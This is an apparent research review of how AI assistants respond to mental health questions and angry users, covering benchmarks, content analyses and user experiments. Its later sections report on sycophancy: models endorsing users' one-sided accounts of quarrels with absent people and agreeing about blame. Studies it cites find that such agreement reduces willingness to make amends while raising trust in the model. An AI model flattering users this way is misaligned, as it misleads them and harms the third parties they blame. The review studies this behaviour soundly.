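OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 invented health conversations. For each one, physicians listed the criteria a good reply should meet. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, had clinicians pick out the 610 conversations about mental health, ran 20 models on them and had three AI judges score the replies. The best score was 0.63 out of 1. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were statistically tied for the top, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 0.18. On a harder subset of 119 conversations, no model scored above 0.42.

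A score of 0.63 means that the model earned 63% of the available points, not that 37% of what it wrote was false. A reply loses points for leaving out anything the physicians wanted. The newest models, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored slightly below their makers' previous releases, although the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was marginal. Flathers and colleagues conclude that skill in mental health conversations does not automatically improve with general ability.

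The scores in Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), *K-Bench*, look much better. The researchers tested 125 set-ups of 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated users, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o did the scoring and matched the agreed ratings of six clinicians on 94.2% of the items, compared with 89.4% agreement among the clinicians themselves. The best overall score was 98.96 out of 100.

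GPT-5.5 scored 99% on K-Bench but had scored only 0.62 out of 1 on the mental health part of HealthBench. The difference is probably due mainly to the marking schemes. HealthBench uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, which can require particular facts. K-Bench applies one general set of standards to all 200 cases, and most current models meet them. A 99% score on a mental health benchmark therefore means very little unless the reader knows what earned the points.

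K-Bench shows one weakness in the models, which is exploring risk, or asking for the information needed to understand how much danger someone is in. Their scores for this averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, while their clinical judgement averaged 99.8. Instructions to behave like a therapist helped mainly the weaker models, and settings that let models reason more did not help on average. Vowels and colleagues built the benchmark for emergencies, but failing to ask also matters in an ordinary quarrel, because an assistant that doesn't ask what happened cannot tell whether a user needs a kinder interpretation of events or a plan for changing the situation.

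### Which treatments assistants recommend

For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched for research on harm and found 119 articles. Based on several of these, they conclude that chatbots generally do not follow professional guidelines or standards well enough. The review covers different models from different years, so it describes the research better than it describes any assistant people use now.

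Guidelines are also hard to use as a standard, because experts often disagree about the right advice for the same person. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, therefore ran an audit with no answer key. They wrote 19 short cases, each in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. They asked 41 models what they would recommend, and whether they would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps, and collected 35,055 replies.

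For well-known conditions, the models mostly agreed with one another and usually named the standard treatment. They recommended CBT in 92.5% of the relevant replies about generalised anxiety and a version of CBT for insomnia in 91.7% of those about chronic sleeplessness.

The case closest to everyday distress described someone who had felt stressed and a bit low for two weeks after starting a demanding job, but was sleeping and eating normally and already settling in. The researchers included it as a case that needed no treatment. When asked openly what they would recommend, the models showed sensible restraint, naming an average of 1.6 interventions, compared with 11.8 across all cases. But when asked whether there were any apps they would recommend, they seldom said no, and 84% of the replies suggested Headspace, a meditation app, compared with 6.5% of the replies to the open question.

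A question that mentions a kind of solution tends to get that kind of solution, which resembles the effect of "I truly believe" in the myth test. Across all the cases, models commonly recommended 777 options in reply to such specific questions, and 136 of these were ones that models rated as poor first choices when they scored a full list. For the open question, 8 of 239 were. Many of the 136 were procedures such as brain stimulation, and the models often attached conditions, so the figures exaggerate the problem for self-help. Still, "are there any good ways to let my anger out?" is likely to get a list of ways to let it out, while "how can I feel less angry?" might not.

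The replies in the audit also gave users little they could check. In replies about therapy, the models called an option "evidence-based" 47% of the time and the "gold standard" 26% of the time. Yet fewer than 1% of all replies to patients and relatives named NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. About 95% of the replies to patients and relatives recommended seeing a professional, which is prudent but offers little guidance to someone who is angry with their sister.

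Flathers and colleagues sent each question to the models directly, in a single message. The apps that people use add the developer's instructions, memory of earlier chats and often web search, so their answers may differ.

### Leading someone through a technique

Delivering CBT takes different skills from recommending it. An established way to test a therapist's delivery is for an expert to read or watch a whole session and rate how well the therapist carried out each part of the treatment. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a chatbot that delivers behavioural activation, which treats depression by helping people to plan and do rewarding activities. The purpose-built chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with detailed instructions that took it through seven phases in order.

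In one study, GPT-4o played 48 young people with depression in sessions with a chatbot, and ten clinicians, eight of them advanced trainees, rated the sessions. The average rating was 4.03 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory for a human therapist. The chatbot completed all seven phases every time, and the clinicians gave it 5.90 for the safety of its messages. It did worst at explaining why rewards matter (2.92) and at helping people track how their activities affected their mood (3.02). The clinicians' main criticism was that it did not critically assess whether a plan suited the person or was realistic.

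CBT for anger depends on a log of triggers and a therapist's corrections, so poor tracking and uncritical feedback would weaken it too.

Real users would probably have been more difficult than the simulated ones, which the clinicians rated at 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. The clinicians said the simulated users agreed to suggestions too readily. Only one clinician rated each session, so the scores may also depend on who did the rating.

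While developing their chatbot, Kuhlmeier and colleagues found that it followed the treatment less closely when they gave it more freedom in conversation, so they went back to a fixed order of phases. This is the most useful result for judging ordinary assistants, because an assistant asked about an argument at work has no such script unless the user writes one.

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. One was about a conflict between a partner and parents, and the other was about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies as if to a real client. The researchers sent the same messages to the May 2024 versions of seven unscripted chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They then counted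 what the therapists and chatbots did, on average, over the conversation.

| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists then read conversations with three of the chatbots without knowing which was which. They liked how the chatbots acknowledged feelings, but disliked how quickly the chatbots gave advice and how general it was. One therapist said of a ChatGPT suggestion to do something relaxing, "It's just so generic".

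The most relevant criticism for anger concerned Pi, a companion chatbot. In the scenario about the partner and parents, Pi took the user's side after hearing very little about the situation. Pi said it was unfortunate that the user's girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats" and that the user deserved someone respectful. Therapists thought this response judged the girlfriend and might amplify the user's anger towards her.

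The therapists' view of good practice reflects a particular idea of therapy. Several said that therapy should help clients find their own answers, but therapists who treat anger with CBT routinely teach skills and suggest exercises. Making more suggestions is therefore not a fault in itself. The counts are worrying because the chatbots made so many suggestions after asking few questions.

Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations, especially in a crisis. Their evidence about crises was strong at the time, since only three of the seven chatbots gave the suicidal user a specific phone number to call. Newer models' high scores for clinical judgement in K-Bench suggest that they handle crises far better. They may still tend to give advice before asking questions, since they scored lower for exploring risk.

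### What the studies of harm measure

Diel and colleagues' review also shows how researchers study harm. Of its 119 articles, 29 examined chatbots for mental health support. Of those 29, 18 were benchmark studies or tests with written cases, and only two observed conversations between patients and chatbots. Researchers typically start each written-case test in a new chat with no history, although real users often return to an assistant that retains information from earlier chats. Diel and colleagues add that reply quality declines after several messages in the same chat.

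Even a reply that every expert calls harmful may do no harm if the user ignores it. The review found no research that measured how such replies affect people's symptoms. A survey it cites suggests that regular users rarely see harmful content. The researchers who built the mental health part of HealthBench say that its scores are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for support. The same applies to every benchmark described here, so safety and effectiveness have to be tested in trials with users.

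Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles on benefits, so their review cannot show whether assistants do more harm than good overall. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and their reviewers agreed only moderately on which articles to include.

### How few tests concern anger

These tests barely cover anger. It is the subject of one of the 50 myths and of five of the 100 questions in *CounselBench*, too few to show how well a model handles it. None of the 19 cases in *Curbside Chatbots* is about anger, and it is not among the nine largest categories in *HealthBench-Psych*, whose three largest are mental health around pregnancy and birth, anxiety, and psychiatric medication. The simulated users in K-Bench are mostly in danger, and those in the behavioural activation study are depressed.

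Benchmarks tend to be organized by diagnosis because guidelines and exams are. Everyday anger is not a diagnosis, so researchers have no official answer to compare an assistant's reply with. However, the trials are detailed enough to base a marking scheme on. A reply to "should I hit a pillow or go for a run?" could earn points for each statement that the trials support and lose points for promising a cure.

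Researchers would then need to ask the question in several ways, since the wording changed the answers in both the myth test and the audit of recommendations. One version could be neutral, another could come from someone who says that hitting the pillow always works for them, and a third could include a page from a self-help book that recommends it. If an assistant's advice is based on the evidence, it should be much the same each time.

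## Analyses of what assistants say to angry or upset people

When upset people tell an assistant what happened, its reply may comfort them, explain their feelings, take their side or suggest something to do. To measure how often assistants do each of these things, researchers use content analysis. They collect replies, divide them into sentences or phrases and label each one. This method describes replies but does not measure whether they help anyone, so its results are most informative when compared with clinical trials.

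### What a typical reply contains

For *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages as if from people with mild or moderate everyday difficulties. The messages varied in length and ranged from venting to practical requests. Team members with clinical experience removed six that sounded unnatural, leaving 54. The same three models then answered each message in a fresh conversation, with no instruction to act as a therapist. Two coders with clinical training, who did not know which model wrote each reply, labelled the 162 replies and grouped the labels into eight categories.

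| What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges or validates the user's experience | 89.5% |
| Suggests ways to handle the emotion | 84.6% |
| Interprets the emotion, for example by explaining why it arose | 67.3% |
| Makes practical suggestions about the situation | 49.4% |
| Invites the user to reflect, or asks for details | 35.2% |
| Offers simple encouragement or other remarks | 33.3% |
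| Names an emotion that the user had not named | 32.1% |
| Addresses safety | 3.1% |

The models interpreted people's feelings about twice as often as they asked about them. Scholich and colleagues saw a similar tendency to tell rather than ask in older chatbots. Models differed, though, with Claude Opus 4.7 inviting reflection in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten.

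Gemini also named users' emotions much more often. GPT-5.5 and Claude did so in about 20% of replies, so the overall figure implies that Gemini did so in more than half. Naming a feeling may weaken it a little, but the name can be wrong. A man who is annoyed with his brother and reads that he must feel betrayed may come to see the quarrel as a betrayal. Notsu and colleagues point out that a wrong label does harm only if the user adopts it, and that asking users what they feel lets them find and test their own labels.

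The 84.6% for handling emotion covers very different kinds of advice, including reinterpreting the event (reappraisal), calming techniques, self-compassion, tips for dealing with other people and, presumably, screaming into a pillow. It therefore doesn't show how often the models recommended reappraisal, which has decent evidence behind it.

The study has other limitations. The models answered messages they had written themselves, which may name emotions more neatly than messages real upset people would write. The coders settled their differences by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed. The study covers everyday difficulties in general and gives no separate figures for anger.

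Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, for which six models answered Reddit posts from people seeking support. In the first part of the study, the three models tested paraphrased the post in at least 97% of replies, and validated the person's feelings and gave advice in about 90% or more. Their replies tended to open by restating the problem and validating the feeling, then alternate advice with references back to the person's story. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies, compared with 40% of replies by people with psychology degrees. In a second, larger sample, it fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of popular Reddit comments.

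Some of the uniformity is probably due to the researchers' instructions, which were to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. Readers rated the models' replies in the first sample as more empathic than the human ones. But a single template for anger is a problem because angry people need different things. Someone whose boss keeps changing the rota may need a plan for talking to the boss, while someone brooding over a remark from last year may need to stop going over it.

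### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A label such as "validates the user's experience" can cover both validating a feeling and endorsing an accusation. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) designed their study to separate the two. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer each one three times, once with no special instruction, once with an instruction to respond as a close friend, and once with an instruction to respond as a licensed therapist.

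Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked every reply for nine behaviours and graded each one they found on a scale of 1 to 4. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measures rise and fall together, sorted the nine behaviours into three groups.

| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the user's feelings as understandable |
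| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Helps the user calm down |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the user's worth or abilities |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another interpretation of events |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction with general psychology |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Disputes the user's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | Presents the user's guess about motives or outcomes as fact |
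| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the user's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotion above the level the user expressed |

Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04) and very little with Reframe (−0.10). A reader therefore can't tell from a reply's warmth whether it takes the user's side.

The soothing behaviours each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, the reframing ones in 68% to 85%, and the endorsing ones in 19% to 40%. The endorsement figures may be too high because the scoring guide is inconsistent. Its lowest grade for appraisal endorsement, "No endorsement", covers replies that merely repeat the user's interpretation as the user's own view, but its sample answer counts such a reply as containing the behaviour.

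Replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on Endorse than replies to requests for advice, and 0.58 higher on Soothe. The difference in Endorse shrank to 0.23 when the researchers adjusted for the post's length, topic, negativity and level of conflict. People who vent may still differ in ways the researchers didn't adjust for. For example, some may have better reason to blame somebody, which would make agreeing with them less of a mistake.

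The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret because each post received all three replies. The table shows the change from the reply with no instruction, in standard deviations.

| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the model more soothing, but only the friend took the user's side more often. The friend replies presented the user's guesses as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did, and agreed with the user about blame 7 points more often. They did not heighten emotion any more than the therapist replies did. This agreement would be easy to miss because it is calm. The gap between the two roles was wider for venting posts, so someone who asks an assistant to be their friend and then vents about a colleague is likely to get the most agreement.

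These are modest shifts in the first reply of one model. An earlier test with GPT-5.3 and differently worded instructions produced shifts in the same directions but of different sizes. Chi and colleagues did not study later replies, where agreement could build up or a model could start to push back. They also did not measure how the replies affected anyone's anger.

### What readers notice

Endorsement is hard to spot even for people with training. Two clinically trained raters independently scored 60 of the replies, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Correcting for chance matters for rare behaviours, because two raters who always answered "no" would agree almost perfectly without having noticed anything. The raters reached 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse (confidence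 interval 0.04 to 0.64).

The AI judges did fairly well by this standard. Their kappas against the average of the two human raters ran from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three groups. Li and colleagues found that AI judges overrated answers to mental health questions, but recognising a behaviour from a written description may be easier than judging quality. Because the AI judges agreed with people, the results for the full set of replies are more believable, though the human ratings on Endorse are themselves not very reliable.

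The researchers then asked 94 US adults without such training to look for the same behaviours. Each person read one post with its three replies, and about three people rated each reply. By majority vote, they identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. When both trained raters found no endorsement, the majority agreed 86% of the time, so people were mostly overlooking endorsement rather than guessing.

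The raters also found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the replies with no instruction 2.73. But the raters were reading about strangers' problems and had a list of behaviours to look for. Someone who is angry with their own sister has no such list, and a reply that agrees with what they already believe will probably seem sensible to them.

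### How training can favour agreement

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that developers train assistants on people's preferences. A model writes two replies to the same message, a person picks the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like it. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

Chi's ratings support only a weaker version of this. The readers did not find the friend replies more helpful, so training a model on their choices would hardly have encouraged endorsement, but it would not have discouraged it either. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite stronger evidence. In several studies people preferred sycophantic models, and in another, training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic.

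The habit may start before preference training, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training stages of models including SmolLM3, a small open model. One test used posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, the base version of SmolLM3 validated the writer in 14.4% of replies. The figure fell to 4.7% after mid-training, which comes before fine-tuning, then rose to 62.0% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. It fell to 52.1% after preference training, the next stage.

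In this model, most of the harm came from training on the sample replies, and training on preferences slightly reduced it. Human preferences may still have contributed, since whoever assembled the samples may have chosen replies that people like. Acceptance of the writer's framing also stayed at about 90% through both later stages. Training may have affected a larger commercial model differently.

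Studies of finished models have found that they side with users more than people do. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy, found that every model it tested validated users more, answered less directly and accepted the user's framing more readily than people responding to the same requests for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to the team's 2025 preprint, they counted only explicit approval or disapproval of what the user had done, not hints or soft language. The preprint also reports that the models approved too often on 2,000 forum posts where the community had blamed the writer. In the team's experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict.

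A forum vote is a doubtful standard of right and wrong, and a model can disagree with it without flattering anyone. A better test is to also present the conflict to the model from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is contradicting itself, regardless of who was at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation.

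A model that disagrees with users more often doesn't necessarily give better responses. In *ELEPHANT*, Google's Gemini sided with 18% of the writers whom the forum had blamed, the lowest rate of any model, but it also blamed 47% of the writers whom the forum had cleared. A model like that would give poor support to an angry person who had been badly treated.

Sycophancy is worse when a user is angry at somebody else, because that person is not there to object. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists building on "one-sided narratives about absent third parties" as a form of sycophancy. When a user is furious with a colleague, the assistant hears only the user's account, but it can still treat that account as one side of the story.

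Chi's team, Notsu's team, and Flathers and colleagues sent their messages directly to the models, not through the apps that most people use. As the title of *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* indicates, sycophancy in interpersonal conflicts varies with how people reach the model, so the rates in these studies may not match what app users see.

### Two replies to one angry message

The invented message and two replies below show what these coding schemes detect and what they miss. Suppose the woman whose colleague left her name off a report writes to an assistant: "Dana sent out the report I spent a month on with only her name on it. She did it to take the credit and I'm furious." The second column uses the nine behaviours from Chi's study, and the third compares each sentence with the trials of anger, talking and CBT.

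Constructed reply A:

| Sentence | Behaviour | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No wonder you're furious." | Emotional validation (Soothe) | Partly supports it: people feel comforted, but don't seem to recover faster |
| "Dana obviously wanted the credit for herself." | Appraisal endorsement (Endorse) | Against: it strengthens the interpretation that reappraisal would question |
| "It was completely wrong, and it shows you what she's like." | Moral concordance (Endorse) | Against, for the same reason: it turns one act into a verdict on her character |
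| "Go and punch a pillow until it's out of your system." | None | Against: hitting things does little on average, and picturing Dana may make the anger worse |
| "What else has she pulled?" | Emotional amplification (Endorse) | Against: it invites rumination |

Constructed reply B:

| Sentence | Behaviour | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes sense that you're furious after a month's work." | Emotional validation (Soothe) | Partly supports it, as in reply A |
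| "Before you write to her, sit somewhere quiet for ten minutes and breathe slowly." | Regulatory containment (Soothe) | Supports it, though the effect is smaller in people who are already angry, and most trials taught the skill over weeks |
| "Once you're calmer, ask yourself whether she could have used the names from an old draft." | Cognitive reappraisal (Reframe) | Supports it for milder anger, which is why it comes after the breathing |
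| "Then ask her to add your name and send it round again." | None | Supports it as part of CBT, which teaches assertiveness; trials have not isolated this step |
| "Has this happened before?" | None | No direct trial, but the answer shows whether the old draft is a believable explanation |

The two replies look much alike under Notsu's categories, because both validate the feeling, suggest a way to handle it and ask a question. Chi's scheme separates them, mainly because of the second and third sentences of reply A. But the scheme has no code for bad advice about what to do with anger, and a judge could even score the pillow advice as containment, since it is meant to calm the woman down.

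Counting questions is not enough, as the last sentences show. "What else has she pulled?" and "Has this happened before?" are both about Dana's past behaviour, but only the first assumes that she is guilty and invites more evidence against her.

Reply B also has a weakness, because it offers the reappraisal while the woman is still furious. An assistant could send only the validation, the breathing and the question, and keep the old draft for later. That might well be the best reply, but it would score low on reframing in a study that codes only the first reply.

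### How often assistants recommend hitting something

No study seems to have counted how often assistants recommend physical venting, but some replies do recommend it. Gueorguieva and colleagues quote GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game was getting out of control. It suggests jumping jacks or push-ups to "release pent-up energy", which reflects the hydraulic model of anger. The reply also recommends deep breathing and reframing the loss, which both have better support. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) quotes a chatbot reply that lists punching a pillow as a way to express pain.

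Two examples show that it happens, but not how often, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. The evidence on what assistants usually suggest is more reassuring, but vague. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes a comparison of messages written by people with messages written by ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Belén López-Pérez, one of the researchers, says a person might suggest a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot tends to add step-by-step strategies such as breathing techniques or ways to reframe a thought. Both strategies fit the trials, but she was describing a tendency, and the university doesn't say how often each technique appeared.

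The count would not be hard to make, because Gueorguieva and colleagues have already marked which phrases in their replies are advice. Someone could sort the phrases from replies to angry posts by whether they raise arousal, lower it, offer a new interpretation or deal with the situation. If none of 300 replies to angry people recommended hitting or screaming into something, the true rate for messages like those would probably be below 1%.

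## Experiments on people who used AI for anger and distress

Researchers can only learn whether an assistant's advice calms people down or leads them to apologise by having people use a chatbot and measuring the effects afterwards. Most such experiments have measured stress, low mood or people's views of a conflict. Two measured anger itself, both within minutes of the chat.

The experiments also used different systems. Some people used a general-purpose assistant much as they would at home, while others used a purpose-built chatbot or a general-purpose model that the researchers had instructed to behave in a particular way. Good results from a carefully instructed model are weak evidence of what happens when someone complains to an ordinary app.

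### Venting to a chatbot

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, had 150 people vent in two ways, a week apart. According to a summary by SMU, a university in Singapore, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person in each session. In one session they spent ten minutes telling My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, about it, and in the other they typed their thoughts into a Word document. The order varied between participants so that it wouldn't favor either method.

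People reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chat than after the writing. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly. The chat also did not make people feel significantly more supported or less lonely, so a sense of company probably doesn't explain the result.

Since participants vented in both sessions, the experiment compares venting with and without replies. The replies may have distracted people from the grievance or offered another way of looking at it. Participants also knew which method they were using and may have expected more from the chatbot.

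In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 279 people to vent either to an AI chatbot or to someone they believed was human. An AI wrote the replies for both groups, and the researchers lightly edited one set to pass as a person's. Both groups felt less stressed, less lonely and more supported. The researchers did not list anger among the improvements.

Every participant in the 2026 experiment vented to a partner that replied, so the improvements may be no larger than those from ten minutes of doing something else. For example, perceived support rose in this experiment, but in the 2025 experiment chatting had no significant advantage over writing on this measure.

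### Why relief after ten minutes does not test catharsis

The 2025 result doesn't show that it helps to "let it out", because it comes from a rating taken straight after the chat. According to the catharsis hypothesis, expressing anger discharges it, so less should remain later, when the person thinks about the offence again or meets the offender. Zech and Rimé's participants also felt relieved after talking about an upsetting event, but they recovered no faster than anyone else.

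Another problem for the hypothesis is that people who typed into a document were expressing their anger too. Discharge could explain the chatbot's advantage only if people expressed more anger when the chatbot answered them, and the ratings do not show whether they did.

A proper test could go like this:

1. Recruit people who are angry with someone now, and have them rate their anger.
2. Assign them at random to one of four groups. One vents to a chatbot that only encourages them to go on, one vents in a document, one chats with the same chatbot about something unrelated, and one sits quietly.
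3. Have everyone rate their anger again at the end of the session.
4. Two days later, remind them of the offence, for example by having them reread the message that angered them, and take a third rating.
5. Measure behaviour as well, such as how hostile a reply they write to the other person.

The catharsis hypothesis predicts that both venting groups will be less angry and less hostile than the quiet group at steps 4 and 5. If they are less angry only at step 3, venting brings relief without discharging the anger. The group that chats about something unrelated shows how much of the relief comes from distraction. The chatbot must not offer advice or new interpretations, because any benefit might then come from reappraisal.

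Psychologists already use delayed reminders, as Nils and Rimé did, and measures of behaviour, as Bushman did, but no published experiment seems to have combined these methods with a chatbot.

### Reappraisal by a chatbot

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih ran the much larger of the two experiments on anger, with 1,208 full-time employees in the US. Each participant wrote at least 80 words about a recent incident at work that had made them angry and rated their anger about it from 1 to 7. They then exchanged five rounds of messages with a partner described as an expert in emotion regulation, and could continue for as long as they liked. They rated their anger again immediately afterwards.

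The partner was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with instructions to help the person see the incident differently, for example by considering that a difficult colleague might have personal problems. For about half the participants, the model also had to validate the person's feelings. It named the emotion, treated it as legitimate and claimed to share it, with phrases such as "I feel concerned too".

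The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. The others believed they were writing to Emily Carter, a consultant with an invented LinkedIn profile. To make the deception work, the researchers had the model take 30 to 50 seconds to answer and make occasional typing mistakes in all four groups.

Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10. The table shows the fall in each group and how well participants thought the conversation had helped them manage their anger.

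| Partner's label | What the model did | Fall in anger (points) | Perceived success (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal | 0.92 | 3.44 |
| AI | Reappraisal and validation | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human | Reappraisal | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human | Reappraisal and validation | 1.49 | 4.30 |

Anger fell by 1.21 points overall, about 0.9 standard deviations of the starting scores, which would be an unusually large effect for one short conversation. But everyone in the experiment had a chat, so there is no measure of how far anger would have fallen without one. Participants gave their first rating just after describing the incident in detail, when it was freshest in their minds. They also knew that their partner was supposed to make them less angry.

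Webb and colleagues found an average effect of 0.36 for reinterpreting an event, in experiments that did have comparison groups. As a rough estimate, reappraisal with an effect of that size would account for about half a point here, less than half of the fall.

The differences between the groups are better evidence. When people knew they were talking to an AI, adding validation to reappraisal reduced anger by a further 0.26 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. This effect is small, but clearer validation may have a larger one, since only 62% of the people who received validation recognised it. Validation did not significantly reduce negative feelings in general.

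In Nils and Rimé's experiment, a sympathetic listener left people more upset at first, but this effect was gone two days later. The benefit of validation in Li and Shih's experiment might not last either.

*Rethinking negative emotional scenarios* (2024) reports four experiments in which GPT-4 and people wrote reappraisals, or reinterpretations, of upsetting situations. In one experiment, the situations came from participants' own experiences. Judges rated GPT-4's reappraisals as more effective, more novel and more empathic, even when the people were offered money to do well. Reappraisals that stayed close to the details of the situation tended to score higher, whoever wrote them, while complex language made little difference. The effectiveness ratings show that someone thought the text would help, but not that reading it made an angry person feel better.

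A chatbot can also leave it to the user to reinterpret the situation. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a US technology company worked through a stressful situation with a purpose-built chatbot based on GPT-4o. It asked eleven questions in a fixed order. The first seven covered the situation and the thoughts, feelings and actions it had led to, much like the log in CBT for anger. In the last four, the chatbot asked users to question their reaction and look for another perspective. It could acknowledge an answer or ask for more detail, but its instructions barred it from giving advice or offering a new perspective itself.

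Stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This was a feasibility study with no control group, so some or all of the fall may again have happened without the chatbot. The researchers also report that participants' language became less negative as the conversation went on, which would be expected because the chatbot asked about their troubles at the beginning and about opportunities at the end.

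Some participants liked the chatbot's structure and came away with concrete next steps, while others found it scripted. One of its questions is whether the trigger justifies the strength of the person's reaction. A mildly stressed employee may find that useful, but someone who is furious could easily hear it as a rebuke.

### Does it matter who seems to be replying?

In Li and Shih's experiment, which used the same model throughout, believing that the partner was human reduced anger by a further 0.32 points with plain reappraisal and 0.31 points with validation. Both reductions were slightly larger than the one from validation.

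Li and Shih may have slightly overestimated the effects of telling people that their partner was human. They excluded 87 people who had been told this and didn't believe it, but applied no such test to the AI groups. If suspicious people are also harder to calm, excluding them only from the human-label groups would exaggerate the label's effect.

In the 2026 venting experiment, people improved by similar amounts whichever label they saw. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so this result doesn't contradict Li and Shih.

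*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments in which 3,341 employed US adults received support from a person or an AI after minor slights such as a rude remark. Some experiments were simulations, and others used real conversations. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and this was associated with better well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations more than a person's did, and they rated its support as more effective.

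The difference may depend on who the human was. Li and Shih's invented human was an expert, and in their statistical analysis, perceived expertise accounted for 84% of the label's effect on anger. Raveendhran and Foulk's human supporters were coworkers or strangers. People may prefer a human expert to an AI, but prefer an AI to a colleague who might think less of them. No experiment seems to have varied both the human's expertise and the risk of being judged.

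People who use an assistant at home already know it is an AI, so the top two rows of the table, with falls of 0.92 and 1.18, are closest to their situation.

### What agreement does to people

An assistant that endorses a user's account of a quarrel can make them feel better about it but also make it harder to end. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three experiments that tested this. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had adjusted to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

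The table shows the differences, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, between people who met with agreement and those who met with disapproval.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising and changing one's own behaviour. The effects are smallest for real conflicts, where people know much more than they have told the AI and have had time to make up their minds. Half a point is still a notable change after one conversation. Participants' letters to the other person showed the same pattern, with 75% of those who met with disapproval apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who met with agreement.

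People nevertheless trusted the agreeable AI more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that participants in the experiment on real conflicts rated the agreeable AI higher for competence and integrity, and were 13% more willing to consult it again. They often described it as objective or fair. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much as a reply they believed came from a human.

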